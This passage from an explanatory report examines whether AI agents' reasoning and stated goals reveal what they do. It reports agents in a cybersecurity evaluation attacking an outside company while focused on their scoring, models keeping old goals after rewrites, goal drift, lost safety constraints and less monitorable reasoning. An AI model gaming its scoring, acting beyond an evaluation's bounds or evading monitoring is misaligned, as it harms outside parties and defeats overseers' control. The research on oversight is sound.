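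A scaffold can also remove a rule by accident. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes research in which condensing an agent's history silently erased safety constraints from the start of the run. A summary that keeps only what seems useful for the task can easily leave out a prohibition that hasn't come up yet. An inspector would still find the original instructions in the log, although the model no longer had them.

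### Astra's reasoning and the agents that studied their scorer

In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI stated that the model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that it was less useful to a person or another program trying to detect what the model was doing. This is a reason to rely less on the encouraging results with small Qwen models. One possible explanation is that a more capable model can do more within a single forward pass and so needs to write down fewer steps, but OpenAI's statement alone doesn't establish this.

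In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that the agents' main goal seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them.

An observer who read the assigned goal would have known what the evaluators wanted the agents to do, and could have expected them to try hard to succeed. The observer would have had little reason to expect the scoring to become the agents' main interest or to lead them outside the evaluation. Even in hindsight, the written goal is consistent with two explanations of why this happened. The agents may have studied the scoring to complete their assignment, or training that rewarded high scores may have left them with an interest in scoring that they would bring to other assignments. These explanations lead to different predictions about how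 the agents would behave on a task that nobody scores.

METR examined the agents' reasoning and their interactions with one another as well as their actions. Its conclusion about the agents' motives suggests that investigators can learn from a full record even when the assigned goal is uninformative, at least if they know that something has gone wrong.

### What each result implies for the three claims

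Nearly all of these experiments used text that people could read, so they mostly test whether the text was effective and complete. An agent's text is not always readable, however. ARC Prize, for example, received Astra's earlier reasoning in a form it could not read.

| Result | Is the text effective? | Is the text complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Models left planted biases and hints out of their reasoning | Not tested | No |
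| Models reached the same answer after researchers damaged their reasoning | Not always; it depends on the task | Doubtful where the answer didn't depend on the reasoning |
| The file-managing agent followed swapped reasoning | Yes for a whole argument, rarely for one edited fact | Nearly, for the final step to the command; unknown for what shaped the reasoning |
| An accurate table of locks didn't prevent violations | Partly | No |
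| Damaged lessons barely changed success rates | Weakly on average, though they changed some runs | Doubtful |
| Trading agents drifted from a goal that stayed in the prompt | Yes, but past behaviour in the transcript competed with it | The goal alone was not; the full transcript explained more |
| Some models kept their old goal after researchers rewrote it | Depends on the model | The new goal alone was not |
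| Game-building agents stayed on task for hours | Probably, but nobody edited the goal to check | Not tested |
| OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less monitorable | Not settled by the statement | Harder for an overseer to rely on |
| Agents in a cyber evaluation focused on how it scored them | Not tested | The assigned goal alone was not |
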